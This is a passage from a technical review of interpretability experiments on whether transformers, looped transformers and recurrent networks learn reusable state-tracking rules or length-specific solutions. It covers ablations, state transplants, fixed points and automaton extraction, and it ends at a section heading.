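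The two groups also behaved differently on longer inputs. Li and colleagues defined a cut-off as the length at which accuracy drops below 98%. Models were accurate up to about the training length of 100, and then their accuracy fell steeply. In scan models, the state and its parity had the same cut-off. In parity-associative models, the cut-off for parity was much longer than for the full state, so the two parts of the algorithm failed separately. Scan models generally did better on longer inputs. The researchers did not find out why the scan models' accuracy fell where it did, although seven rounds of pairing would cover 128 permutations and 12 layers could in principle cover 4,096.

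These models therefore fail on inputs slightly longer than those they were trained on, even though their internal patterns fit an algorithm that can use the same composition rule at every length up to its limit.

### How seed and pretraining affect the outcome

The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. The experiments covered up to 12 orders, several model sizes, and both pretrained and random starting weights. Model size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the scan and the parity shortcut, whether or not they were pretrained. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the scan, while those that started from random weights tended to learn the shortcut.

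These proportions are less certain than the detailed results because there were too many models to run every probe and patch on each. The models were classified instead by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps. By then, the models that would learn a scan were improving on parity and state together, while the others had learned the parity over the full length first.

The effect of pretraining may also depend on how the task is written. When Li and colleagues expressed the $S_3$ permutations as English instructions such as "swap positions 2 and 3", the pretrained Pythia model showed the signature of the parity shortcut, and the model trained from scratch looked more like a scan. This is the opposite of the result with single symbols. Patching is less precise with English instructions because they vary in token length, so the same position can fall in different instructions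 in the clean and corrupted inputs.

Training on another task first could steer the outcome:

- When models starting from random weights first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, they always went on to learn the scan. Each document was a string of $S_3$ permutations drawn from a mixture of four "topics", and each topic favoured certain permutations.
- Learning to predict only the parity first led models to the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even for pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise preferred the scan.
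- Predicting random permutations, as a control, did not change the proportions.

Gradually increasing the length of the training inputs did not favour either algorithm. Five GPT-2 runs trained on the first 10 permutations, then 25, 50 and 100. All five mastered 25, so performance at that length did not distinguish the two algorithms. At 50, the two runs that learned the scan generalised to the extra length, but the three that learned the parity shortcut did not.

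### Why a matching signature is not proof

Li and colleagues stress that the signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient" conditions for the algorithms. A model without the signature of a scan is probably not running one, but other algorithms with a similar flow of information may produce the same signature.

The gap matters for deciding whether a network has learned one rule or separate solutions. Prefix patching shows where information about the first permutation is after each layer, but not how the network combines it with information from other positions. A network could combine neighbouring blocks in pairs but have learned a different composition table for each position. Information would move through it as it does in a scan with a single table, so the two networks would have the same signature. The researchers suspect that the scan part of the parity-associative models is brittle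 and may rely partly on memorisation.

Further checks can narrow the possibilities but can't close this gap. The researchers erased the activations at one position at a time and found that every position mattered in early layers, while the important positions were further apart in later layers. They also mapped the strongest attention links in scan models and found a tree, as expected, but with redundant and crossing branches. They think it may be several overlapping trees for the answers at different positions. To learn whether two positions use the same table, a tester would have to take a state from one step and check whether the model can continue from it at another, as researchers have done with looped transformers.

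### Removing an attention layer from sorting models

The sorting models of Gatmiry and colleagues are a simpler case, because removing one part of the network is enough to tell two kinds of solution apart. Each model reads a list of distinct whole numbers and writes them out from smallest to largest. At each step, it must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. The main models have two layers with one attention head each and no positional encodings, and they train on lists of 16 numbers.

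One attention layer is enough for this task, so the researchers removed each layer in turn to see how models trained with two used them. Removing the first layer reduced every model's accuracy to zero. Removing the second left accuracy at 100% in one of the two groups mentioned earlier and near 0 in the other. The researchers call these single-stage and two-stage models, respectively, and only the two-stage models worked on longer lists.

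It would be natural to conclude that the single-stage models had learned a method tied to lists of 16. The actual cause is the spacing of the numbers. If a list contains $K$ different numbers chosen at random from 1 to $N$, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

With numbers up to 256, the average gap is about 15 in a list of 16 and about 4 in a list of 64. In a list of all 256 numbers, every gap is 1. Small gaps are therefore rare in training and common in long lists.

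Single-stage models handle small gaps badly. Their attention spreads over several numbers just above the current one, about 3.6 on average at the training length, and later parts of the network have to select the right one. In two-stage models, attention covers only about 1.5 numbers in each layer. When lists are eight times as long, attention in the first layer covers 8.7 numbers in single-stage models and 3.1 in two-stage models.

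In many two-stage models, the first layer can handle a gap of 1 by itself, and the second becomes essential as gaps grow. At intermediate gaps, the first layer seems to give the second an upper limit for its search. The researchers tested this by forcing the first layer to attend to a chosen number. The second layer's most-attended number then usually lay between the current number and the chosen one.

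The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from lists of the trained length. On these lists, two-stage models can reliably sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, but single-stage models can't. When trained on lists of 32, single-stage models got 89% of the numbers right on such runs, while two-stage models got 100%. Single-stage models also reached 100% when trained on lists of 64, where small gaps between numbers are common.

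Single-stage models therefore fail on a type of input that long lists contain, which is different from having a separate solution for each length. A tester can check for this problem in any task by building short inputs with the unusual features of long ones. If the model fails on those too, its failure on long inputs is little evidence for or against specialised circuits. The parity test with unusual proportions of ones works on the same principle.

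As with permutations, small changes in training decided the outcome. When the two layers' random starting weights had the same scale, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's scale was raised from 0.010 to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012. The researchers think the layer with larger starting weights learns first and may solve the task before the other becomes useful.

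### When the extra layer makes things worse

Reliance on both layers is not always a sign of a more general method. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of model to find the smallest number in a list, some models again needed the second attention layer and others did not, but this time the single-stage models did better on longer lists.

The explanation again depends on which inputs become common as lists grow. The numbers in this task ranged from 1 to 4,096 and could repeat. Two-stage models did worse when many numbers were close to the smallest one, which happens more often in long lists. Single-stage models handled those lists better but had more trouble with repeated numbers. Repeats are difficult because attention adds up. If the smallest number has an attention score of $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the next smallest has a score of $a_2$, the smallest receives more attention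 in total only if

$$a_1 - a_2 > \log n$$

A third task, making change by always taking the largest coin that fits, gave the same direction as sorting but a less clear split.

Even for sorting, the link between needing the second attention layer and handling longer lists depends on the model's design. In a set of models with two attention heads per layer, all worked without the second attention layer, and all sorted longer lists. One-layer models with two heads also sorted longer lists. Among four-layer models with one head per layer, those that needed at least two attention layers succeeded on longer lists, and those that needed only one failed. Ablation reliably shows that two models work differently, but predicting which one will handle longer inputs requires explaining what the removed part does.

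Ablating a component of a trained model is also a different test from training a model without it. *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (2026) describes a recurrent model with a component called a reflex. Damaging the reflex in a trained model shows how much that model relies on it. A version trained without the reflex and one other component reached only 23.8% at ten times the training length, compared with 96.6% for the full model, but it may have learned a different solution. The paper reports the effects of damaging the trained model only at the training length of 5 to 20 tokens, so these results don't test how much the reflex contributes to length generalisation.

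### Has anyone compared the parts needed at different lengths?

The most direct test for specialised circuits would be to compare the parts of a model that matter at length 5 with those that matter at length 8. No published study appears to have done this for a state-tracking model trained on a mixture of lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues, who proposed the specialised circuits, compared numbers of training examples rather than model components.

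The closest experiment concerns ordinary addition. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied the language model gemma-2-2b on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun estimated how much the model's performance depended on each of more than 79,000 connections between its components, and ranked the connections by importance. Sun then measured the correlation between the rankings for every pair of combinations.

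With a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for a match, the combinations formed roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same number of digits
- the numbers differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

Accuracy differed between the families. In some cases, swapping the lengths of the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the order in which numbers are added doesn't affect their sum.

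This result does not fit the idea of one circuit per length very well. Sums of two seven-digit numbers and sums of two eight-digit numbers fell into the same family and shared many important connections, while sums of a two-digit and a seven-digit number matched neither. The model seems to have had several methods for different kinds of sum, each covering a range of lengths.

The number of families also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, and as the threshold approaches 1, every combination becomes its own family. About 80% of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79, so a threshold of 0.6 falls where the count starts to rise quickly. Sun notes that different sets of connections can carry out the same procedure.

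*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) contains an example of this. A language model sees five tokens followed by a target, then the same five tokens again, and has to recall the target. The standard version has ten irrelevant tokens between the target and the repeat, for a total of 21 tokens, and the short version has none, for a total of 11. An automated search found a circuit of 1,392 connections for the standard version and one of 1,498 for the short version. The two circuits shared only about 1,010 of the nearly 1,880 connections that appeared in at least one of them, a Jaccard similarity of 0.539.

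When the researchers tried each circuit on the other version, the two were largely interchangeable, and the one from the standard version worked better on both. Without this test, someone might have reported two length-specific circuits, so a comparison of components should include a check of whether each set works at the other length. The task involves copying and only two lengths, so the result isn't direct evidence about state tracking.

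High overlap can also mislead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks in several language models. With one method, the circuits in Gemma-2 models had similarities of 0.62 to 1.00 at the level of whole components, and the circuits for Boolean logic and for working out which person a sentence refers to were identical. But at the level of individual neurons, the average similarity between tasks was at most 0.12. Two lengths could therefore appear to share a circuit only because the comparison was too coarse.

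The parity network that relies on the fraction of ones would have this problem. It calculates the fraction with the same attention head at every length, but its feed-forward layer uses a different list for each length to turn the fraction into an answer. Comparing attention heads across lengths would show perfect sharing, so a researcher could find the separate lists only by comparing neurons.

### How to run the missing experiment

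The best model to start with is the transformer that learned addition modulo 5 with chain of thought, because its sharing factor of 0.28 is the strongest evidence for specialised circuits. A single-pass model trained on $S_5$ would make a good comparison. Cai and colleagues supply a method for the measurements. To compare two tasks, they replaced each attention head's output with its average over a batch of inputs and recorded the drop in accuracy. This gave each task a map of important heads, and they compared the maps by their average absolute difference. The same procedure could compare lengths:

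1. Train several copies of the model on lengths 2 to 10 until each is accurate at every length.
2. For each length, replace the output of one head or neuron at a time with its average over inputs of that length, and record the drop in accuracy. Averaging over other lengths could disrupt the model by giving it misleading information about the length.
3. Repeat the measurements on a second sample of inputs at each length. The difference between two maps for the same length shows how much of the difference between lengths is noise.
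4. Remove the parts that matter most at length 8 together, then test the model at every length.

The last step matters most because it tests what the parts do and doesn't rely on an arbitrary similarity threshold. Its results should differ depending on which candidate solution the model has learned.

| What the model has learned | Parts that matter at each length | Effect of removing the parts most important at length 8 |
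|---|---|---|
| Transition operator, used for each written state | The same at every length | Failure at every length |
| Scan in a single pass | The same core, with another round of composition at lengths 3, 5 and 9 | Failure at every length |
| Specialised circuits | Different at every length, apart from common input and output stages | Failure mainly at length 8 |

Both a scan and a transition operator should produce general failure in the last step, but they should differ in which parts are important. For specialised circuits, the tester should leave the shared input and output stages in place, since removing them would make every length fail.

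The experiment on the chain-of-thought model needs one more control, because the heads that locate the next input could be specific to one input length even if the update rule is the same for all lengths. Running the same procedure on a model that only copies its inputs would identify those heads.

Testers would also be wise to confirm that the method can detect specialised circuits. They could train a model designed to give each length its own block of neurons, then check that removing one block affects only the intended length. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* similarly says that validating a search for circuits requires a task with two known mechanisms.

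A state-tracking model could contain both a general rule and shortcuts for particular lengths. Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture in *Failure by Interference*, which studied language models closing nested brackets. These models use many components that each promote an answer independently. Some are reliable across a wide range of inputs, while others promote wrong answers, and errors occur when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable components raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100%. In a state-tracking model with both a rule and shortcuts, removing the shortcuts for length 8 might barely affect accuracy, because the general rule would still supply the answer. To detect the shortcuts, the tester should record the probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy, and also remove the parts that matter at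 every length while leaving the length-specific ones intact.

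## Moving internal states to later steps in looped transformers

If a model has a transition operator, the same part of the network handles step 3 and step 13. The most direct test is to copy the model's internal record of the state from one step to another and see whether the model applies the next input to it correctly. Looped transformers suit this experiment because every pass uses the same layers, so a vector from one pass has a reasonable chance of working in another. In an ordinary transformer, layer 8 may need its input in a different form than layer 3 does.

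A looped transformer can apply the same weights on every pass without having learned a single step-by-step rule. Its vectors can encode information about how many passes have happened, and the block can use that information to compute something different on each pass.

### What a successful transplant rules out

Suppose a model starts from one of 100 entities and follows a list of relations, each leading from any entity to exactly one other. Call the entity after $k$ relations $e_k$, and write $f_{r_k}$ for the effect of relation $k$. A researcher copies the vector holding $e_2$, pastes it over the vector holding $e_{12}$, and reads the entity at step 13.

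| Entity at step 13 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $f_{r_{13}}(e_2)$, relation 13 applied to the moved state | The rule in use at step 13 accepts a state from step 2 |
| $f_{r_3}(e_2)$, the entity that originally came next | The vector brought its old continuation with it |
| $e_{13}$, the answer without the transplant | The model does not use the overwritten vector |
| Anything else | The transplant broke the computation, or step 13 needs a different kind of state |

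A probe would find $e_{12}$ in the unpatched model whether or not the model used it, so finding it would not rule out any row. Deleting the vector would show that the model needs it, but not how the model uses it. A transplant tests for one particular wrong answer, which a damaged model would give by chance only about 1% of the time.

Swapping vectors between two inputs at the same step is easier, but it shows only that the model computes from the state, not whether different steps use different versions of the rule.

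*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest same-step result. Its looped transformers simulate small machines whose transition tables appear in the prompt, so the rule changes from one example to the next. After pass 8, the researchers replaced the vector at position 8 with one from a donor run in a different state. In all 237 input pairs where this should have changed the later answers, and in each of ten models, every state and output over the next 24 steps matched the donor's continuation. Replacing one vector therefore redirected the rest of the computation, though only within the trained length of 32.

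### Swaps beyond the training length

Liang and colleagues extended the experiment past the training length, using the relation-following task. Each relation is a permutation of the entities, so the task is not compressible. Their models had three layers and no position codes, and learned only from final answers. The longest training inputs had a starting entity and 11 relations (length 12), so the models were not trained on step 12 or any later step.

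The researchers compared two looped transformer designs. MR-Loop adds the original input again before every pass and makes one pass per input token. DR-Loop takes in the input once, and its number of passes in training varied randomly between two and eight, regardless of input length. The researchers found the internal states with the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to its internal vectors.

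MR-Loop keeps the current entity at a fixed marker at the end of the input while its attention moves along the relations. On inputs with 14 relations, the logit lens decoded the right entity at the marker throughout. The researchers then replaced the marker's vector in one input (the recipient) with the vector from another (the donor) at the same pass. A transition operator should apply the recipient's next relation to the donor's entity. On inputs with 19 relations, the model did so in 100% of cases at step 5, 93.8% at step 11 and 95.2% at step 14. It never gave the recipient's original next entity in these cases.

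They could also change which relation the model applied. At the pass that normally uses relation 14, they replaced the vector at that relation's position with the one from a later pass. In 54 of 58 cases, the model skipped to relation 15 and applied it to the current entity. The vector at each relation evidently indicates whether the model has already used that relation.

The researchers estimated this mark as a single direction, using steps 5 to 11. At step 14, inserting the "used" vector cut accuracy from 93.8% to 9.4%. Adding the direction restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect. MR-Loop's operator therefore finds the next input as well as updating the state, and it does both beyond the training range.

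DR-Loop passes the state along the sequence instead. Each entity appears at the position of the relation that leads to it, and the active region moves forward by one or two positions per pass. The researchers used 64 inputs with 14 relations for the swaps. Each donor input had the same relations as the original but a different starting entity, so the entities differed at every step. The researchers kept the donor's vectors in place from the start of the intervention until the last pass.

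| Overwritten position | Where the researchers looked | Share matching the donor's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Position 6 | 90.6% |
| 5 | Position 14 | 71.9% |
| 5 | Final answer | 73.4% |
| 12 | Position 13 | 56.25% |

The 73.4% figure is high, given that the unpatched model gets only 85.9% of these inputs right. But the patch at position 5 enters the computation at a step covered in training, while the patch at position 12 intervenes directly beyond the training range. The donor's vector at position 12 cannot already contain the answer for step 13, because the model cannot attend to later positions and relation 13 comes later. The model has to compute that answer after the swap.

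A control suggests that 56.25% understates how well the rule works. The researchers inserted a vector from an input with a different history but the same entity at step 12, which should have changed nothing. It still lowered the average probability of the correct entity at step 13 from 0.745 to 0.344. A vector from an input with a different entity lowered it to 0.038. The vector clearly carries more than the entity, and a mismatch in that other information lowers the probability even when the entity matches.

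### From step 2 to step 12

In the stronger test, Liang and colleagues copied DR-Loop's vector for $e_2$ soon after the model had computed it and placed it at several later positions for one pass. Their score is the average probability of the predicted new entity at the next position, taken at the pass where that average is highest. It measures confidence rather than the share of correct answers.

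Moving the state to position 5 gave a score of 0.650. Moving it to position 12 gave 0.336, compared with 0.037 for the entity that had originally followed $e_2$. The model was therefore applying relation 13 to a state from step 2, as the first row of the earlier table predicts. There would be no reason to expect this if the model had learned an unrelated rule for each step.

The score fell to 0.111 by position 14 and 0.057 by position 16. The unpatched model still does fairly well at this depth, giving the correct entity at step 15 an average probability of 0.723 on inputs of the same length. It continues much better from its own state at step 14 than from an early state moved there. The format of the states seems to change gradually along the sequence, and the rule works despite only some of that change. This is good evidence that the model uses one reusable rule close to the training range,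 but weaker evidence that it does so further out.

### States that are readable but unusable

In the same experiment, the researchers also copied the vector five passes later, calling this state "aged" rather than "fresh". The logit lens still identified $e_2$ in 96.9% of the aged vectors. But when the researchers moved these vectors to position 5, the next-step score was only 0.038, compared with 0.650 for the fresh vectors.

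To find out what had changed, they subtracted each aged vector from its fresh counterpart. If $\bar\delta$ is the average of these differences and $s$ is their average length, the shared direction is

$$v = s\,\frac{\bar\delta}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert}$$

Adding $v$ to the aged vectors raised the score from 0.038 to 0.698. Subtracting it from fresh vectors lowered their score to 0.031. The same $v$ also helped at later positions.

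| Position receiving $e_2$ | Fresh | Aged | Aged plus $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.650 | 0.038 | 0.698 |
| 8 | 0.614 | 0.015 | 0.636 |
| 11 | 0.551 | 0.005 | 0.666 |
| 12 | 0.336 | 0.016 | 0.555 |
| 14 | 0.111 | 0.009 | 0.217 |
| 16 | 0.057 | 0.029 | 0.115 |

The direction is not specific to one entity or source. Adding it to aged vectors taken from position 6 and moved to position 14 raised the score from 0.006 to 0.377. Whether the next step can use a vector depends on something other than the entity's identity.

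The position that receives the state must also have been processed in earlier passes, so having the right entity next to the right relation is not enough. When the researchers reset the next relation's vector to its value before the first pass, the score fell from 0.650 to 0.057, even though the logit lens could identify the relation almost perfectly.

Two more DR-Loop models, trained on graphs with 8 and 12 relations, behaved similarly. Swaps at position 5 redirected about half of their final answers. In the 8-relation model, the logit lens identified every aged entity, but the next-step score fell from 0.612 to 0.050, and adding the direction raised it to 0.935. These results come from single training runs, and looped models can differ greatly between runs. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), the standard deviation of accuracy on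 longer binary additions was 0.087 to 0.122 for looped models and under 0.01 for ordinary transformers.

Zhou and colleagues found a related gap between when a position's answer becomes readable and when later positions can use its vector. In their models, the correct answer for position $k$ first appears after pass $k$. They froze each position's vector at that moment, so that later positions had to work from an unchanging copy. Final accuracy fell from 100% to 4.1% in one set of models and 6.3% in another. Freezing each vector four passes later did no harm. Later steps apparently need something that the vector acquires during those extra passes.

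This doesn't contradict the 237 successful swaps, because in those the inserted vector could keep developing. The usable period may also differ from that in Liang and colleagues' model, where a state was usable as soon as it appeared and useless five passes later, so a tester has to find the period for each model.

A high probe score at one pass is therefore weak evidence that the next step can use the state. A low score can also mislead. After 15 passes on inputs with 14 relations, the average probability of the correct intermediate entities was 0.909 in the 8-relation model and 0.067 in the 12-relation model. The 12-relation model had still computed these entities, since they were clearly readable at earlier passes, and it gave more correct final answers (95.3% compared with 82.8%). Probing only the last pass would have identified the wrong model as the one that worked step by step.

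A tester should probe every position after every pass, then test the most promising locations with swaps. If transplanting a readable state fails, they should try vectors from neighbouring passes before concluding that the model does not use that state.

### Why the rule wears out

MR-Loop is the relation-following model whose accuracy collapsed between 19 and 29 relations in the length tests. To find out why, Liang and colleagues built 64 pairs of inputs in which the longer one begins with the same 19 relations as the shorter. The vectors at these 19 relations are identical in both runs because no position can attend to later ones. But the end marker can attend to the ten extra relations in the longer input.

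Just before each step from 12 to 19, the researchers replaced the marker's vector in the longer run with the one from the shorter run at the same pass. The share of correct next entities rose from 5.5% to 83.6%, close to the 84.0% in the shorter runs. The marker's attention to the required relation also rose, from 0.06 to 0.43, although the researchers had not changed it directly.

So the longer input still contained everything needed to carry out the step, and the step failed because of the state it received. The experiment doesn't show exactly what was wrong with that state. The long runs had usually made an error by step 12, so the transplant replaced a wrong entity with a correct one and may also have repaired the vector's format. Each transplant repaired only one step in an otherwise unmodified run, so it is unclear how far the model could have continued.

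Even so, the model had an update that worked at step 19 when it received a good state. A tester who saw only the collapse on long inputs might wrongly conclude that the model had separate solutions for its training lengths.

The mark that shows whether MR-Loop has used a relation also fades at later steps. The gap between "due now" and "used", measured along the direction estimated at steps 5 to 11, stays near 28 up to step 15, then drops to 16.1 at step 21 and 9.1 at step 23. A classifier fitted at the early steps separates relations that are due from those still waiting with about 99% accuracy at steps 13 to 18, but does no better than chance at steps 19 to 25.

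In DR-Loop, the states themselves become less clear at later steps. On inputs with 29 relations, the average peak probability of the correct entity falls from 0.982 at step 5 to 0.713 at step 16. Unclear states are only part of the problem, because even on inputs where the model represents the current entity with a probability of at least 0.8, the average for the next entity is 1.000 after step 5 but 0.776 after step 16. Either the update is less reliable at that depth, or these states have lost something that the logit lens does not measure.

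### Correct answers without a readable trajectory

Some looped models succeed on longer inputs without clearly representing the intermediate states. Liang and colleagues found this mostly on compressible tasks, such as the multiplication rule with a composite modulus. With modulus 11, where no update merges states, a successful MR-Loop model represented nearly the whole trajectory.

DR-Loop showed a wider gap between correct answers and readable intermediate states. In one task, each input selected one of eight functions on 16 states, and half of the functions were bijective. The model answered correctly at lengths up to 20, but many of its intermediate states remained only weakly readable.

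Weak states in the logit lens do not prove that a model skips steps, because the model may store those states in a form its output layer cannot read. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the design that DR-Loop follows, has more direct evidence of a shortcut. In an early version of its relation-following task, models trained on up to 40 relations did well even with 80, which looked like very deep iteration.

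The researchers tested an input with 60 relations by replacing its hidden vectors, one at a time, with those from a random input. Only replacements near the end of the sequence had large effects. The last few relations almost determined the answer, and the model had learned to predict it directly from them. To remove this shortcut, the researchers rebuilt the task so that every relation was a permutation. On the new task, a model trained with eight passes learned inputs with up to 16 relations and generalised to 24.

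Correct answers at twice the training length were therefore no evidence of iteration in the first version of the task. They are some evidence in the second version, because the model has to use every relation, but it could do that with a scan instead of working one step at a time.

Compressible tasks can also spoil the transplant test. If later inputs erase the difference between the donor's state and the original, the final answer should stay the same even in a model that applies the rule perfectly. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by scoring only pairs whose correct continuations differed. On a strongly compressible task, few such pairs may remain at long lengths, so the tester should check the next state instead of the final answer.

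### Adding passes at test time

A looped model often needs more passes than it had in training to handle longer inputs. Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of up to 12 relations with a fixed number of passes. With extra passes at test time, a model trained with six passes handled up to 14 relations, and one trained with eight handled up to 19. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers did not generalise to any longer chains.

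This pattern fits an operator that the model can keep applying, but one pass is not one step. The model that learned 16 relations with eight passes must have averaged about two relations per pass, much like the moving region in DR-Loop.

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compared looping with ordinary depth on a similar task, following a cycle of nodes for a given number of hops. The looped model applied four layers eight times, and the ordinary one had 32 separate layers. At a suitable learning rate, the looped model solved the task in all five runs and the ordinary model in four. Probes showed that the looped model worked through the intermediate nodes gradually. In the ordinary model, on four-hop questions, they detected no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers, then all of them between layers 26 and 30. Swapping in states from an input with a different starting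 node confirmed that the looped model used its intermediate nodes. The two models reached the same answers in different ways, but the comparison did not test inputs longer than those in training.

Extra passes eventually do harm, a problem known as overthinking. In Kohli and colleagues' models, the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor rises and then falls as passes continue. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) similarly describes a limited "extrapolation window" in which more passes help. The ageing of states in DR-Loop may be one cause, since the two designs are nearly the same.

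Running a looped model for too many passes, known as overthinking, can lower its accuracy even if it has learned a good operator. When Zhou and colleagues trained models only on the last answer, accuracy was 100% at pass 32 but 22.3% at pass 64. Models trained on the answer at one randomly chosen position per example still had 99.8% accuracy at pass 64. But the same models' accuracy fell to 4.1% when the researchers froze each state as soon as it became readable. An answer that stays correct through extra passes therefore doesn't guarantee that later steps can use the state behind it.

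### Fixed points and stability

Another line of research asks whether a looped model settles down. A fixed point is a hidden state that another pass leaves unchanged:

$$x^* = f(x^*, x_0)$$

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, argues that a model can safely run for any number of passes only if it reaches a fixed point that attracts nearby states and depends on the input. Both properties are hard to achieve together in a model that reads its input only at the start. For almost all settings of such a model's weights, its fixed points are isolated, so the input can only select one from a predetermined list.

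The experiments support this. Labovich trained models to compute running sums on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit strings. Every model that read the input only once scored 0% on the longer strings, while the best models that read it again on each pass solved the task. Normalising the output of each pass also helped on sudoku and chess.

Re-reading the input and normalising the output of every pass are not enough for unlimited iteration. MR-Loop does both and still fails with 29 relations. Labovich treats stability as necessary but not sufficient.

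*LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) objects that fixed points seem incompatible with a transition operator that has to keep changing the state, as in models that simulate a cellular automaton, where there is always another update to compute. For an input of limited length, whether the two are compatible depends on where the model keeps its states. If each position holds its own state, another pass can recompute every state from the one before it and get the same result, so the finished computation is a fixed point. DR-Loop stores its states this way but cannot recompute them reliably, because its earlier states age. A model that keeps one running state at a marker has to stop updating it after the last input.

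In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for fixed points in four looped language models, mostly using school mathematics problems. In three of them, Huginn, Parcae and a modified Llama, each layer quickly approached its own fixed point, so the hidden state repeated the same cycle on every pass. In the fourth, Ouro, the hidden state kept drifting.

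They also trained small models that differed mainly in $\rho$, which controls how much of the old hidden state carries over directly to the next pass. Training used at most 16 passes. With $\rho = 0.25$, prediction quality stayed steady well beyond 16 passes, while with $\rho = 1$ it got worse and the hidden state kept growing.

Stability of this kind shows that extra passes do no damage, but not that the earlier passes carried out steps of a task. A model that settles after a few passes may have stopped computing anything new. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning. Moving an internal state to a later pass could help decide this, but it requires a task with known intermediate states, which ordinary text rarely provides.

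## Extracting the transition table a network has learned

Moving a state to another step tests one transition at a time, but with a recurrent network, a tester can sometimes write down every transition. If the hidden vectors fall into a small number of distinct states, the tester can list them, record which state each input leads to from each one, and compare the resulting table with the task's own rule. Researchers call this automaton extraction.

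### Building the table

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, describe a simple version of the procedure:

1. Record the hidden vector before the network has read anything. This is the starting state.
2. From that vector, feed in each possible symbol and record the vector that results.
3. If a new vector coincides with one already in the table, treat the two as the same state. Otherwise, give it a new row.
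4. Do the same for every new row, and note the answer the network gives from each vector.

The third step is safe because once two histories have produced the same vector, a recurrent network will give the same outputs for both, whatever inputs come next.

Suppose that a network trained on parity gives the results below, where each letter stands for one hidden vector.

| Vector | Shortest string that reaches it | Answer | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
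|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (none) | even | C | B |
| B | 1 | odd | D | C |
| C | 0 | even | C | D |
| D | 10 | odd | D | C |

All eight transitions lead to vectors already in the table, so the table is complete. The network has four states, but the task needs only two, and the extra ones are redundant. B and D both give the answer "odd", both lead to D after a 0, and both lead to C after a 1, so no input can distinguish them. Merging them makes A and C equivalent too. This leaves one "even" state and one "odd" state. The network switches between them after a 1 and stays in the same state after a 0.

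A standard algorithm by John Hopcroft minimises a transition table automatically. It groups the states by their answers, then splits any group in which the same input sends members to different groups. The result is the smallest machine that behaves the same way, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. A tester can therefore check whether the network has learned the task by minimising both its table and the task's correct table, then comparing the two.

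### What a closed table proves

A table is closed when each possible symbol leads from every row to a row already in the table. The network starts in one of these rows, so it never leaves the table, however long the input. If the table also matches the true rule, the network is right at every length, which no amount of testing on long strings could establish.

Closure is useful evidence only if the table is small enough to write down. Any network's table must close eventually, because a computer stores each number with limited precision, so the network has finitely many possible vectors. For a network with 100 hidden units of 32 bits each, closing the table could take up to 2³²⁰⁰ rows.

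In practice, two vectors that represent the same state are rarely identical, so the tester has to merge vectors that are within some small distance $\epsilon$ of each other. This weakens the proof. Suppose the network's update stretches the distance between two vectors by at most a factor of $L$. If $e_t$ is the distance between the network's actual vector and the one in the table after $t$ steps, then

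$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \epsilon$$

With $L = 0.5$, the distance never exceeds $2\epsilon$, so the table remains a good description no matter how many steps the network takes. With $L = 1$, the distance could reach $1{,}000\,\epsilon$ after 1,000 steps, which may be enough to put the network in the wrong state. Affine recurrent networks cannot correct this drift.

To test whether errors shrink, Chung and colleagues added random noise to the hidden vector at step 20 and compared the rest of the run with an undisturbed run on the same input. The disturbance died away in two nonlinear networks but grew in one affine network. That affine design still tracked $S_3$ accurately up to length 500 with one layer and 1,000 with two, so a table can be useful over a long range even when it can't support a claim about every length. Shrinking errors alone aren't enough to support such a claim, because in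 some of the affine networks all differences decayed, including those that separate one state from another.

The right tolerance for merging states depends on the network. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) derives a safe tolerance for networks whose hidden units are close to 1 or −1. Two different vectors of 100 values, each exactly 1 or −1, have a cosine similarity of at most 0.98, so any pair above 0.98 must be the same state. Units that only approach these limits need a stricter cut-off. For other networks, the extraction should be repeated with several tolerances, and a table that changes between them should be distrusted.

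### A parity network that memorised first

Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent layer of 100 units on all strings of up to 10 digits. They extracted a transition table after every pass through the training data to see how it developed. To build each table, they merged hidden vectors that were closer together than 1% of the vectors' standard deviation.

At first, the small random weights gave only a few states, with arbitrary answers. The table then grew into a complete tree, in which each training string had its own state. A full tree for strings of up to 10 digits has 2,047 states, counting the one before any input. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until the table closed. At that point, the error on longer strings dropped suddenly, at all lengths at once. The trained network was correct on strings of up to 10,000 digits, the longest tested.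 Its table still had many redundant states, but Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

The tree stage shows that a network can apply the same weights at every step and still, in effect, store a separate answer for each string. At that point in training, the network's transition table was not closed, because reading an eleventh digit led to vectors that training had not covered.

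With a fixed tolerance, states could also appear to merge because all the vectors were moving closer together. The researchers ruled this out by measuring the average distance between vectors, which never decreased during training.

### Why states merge

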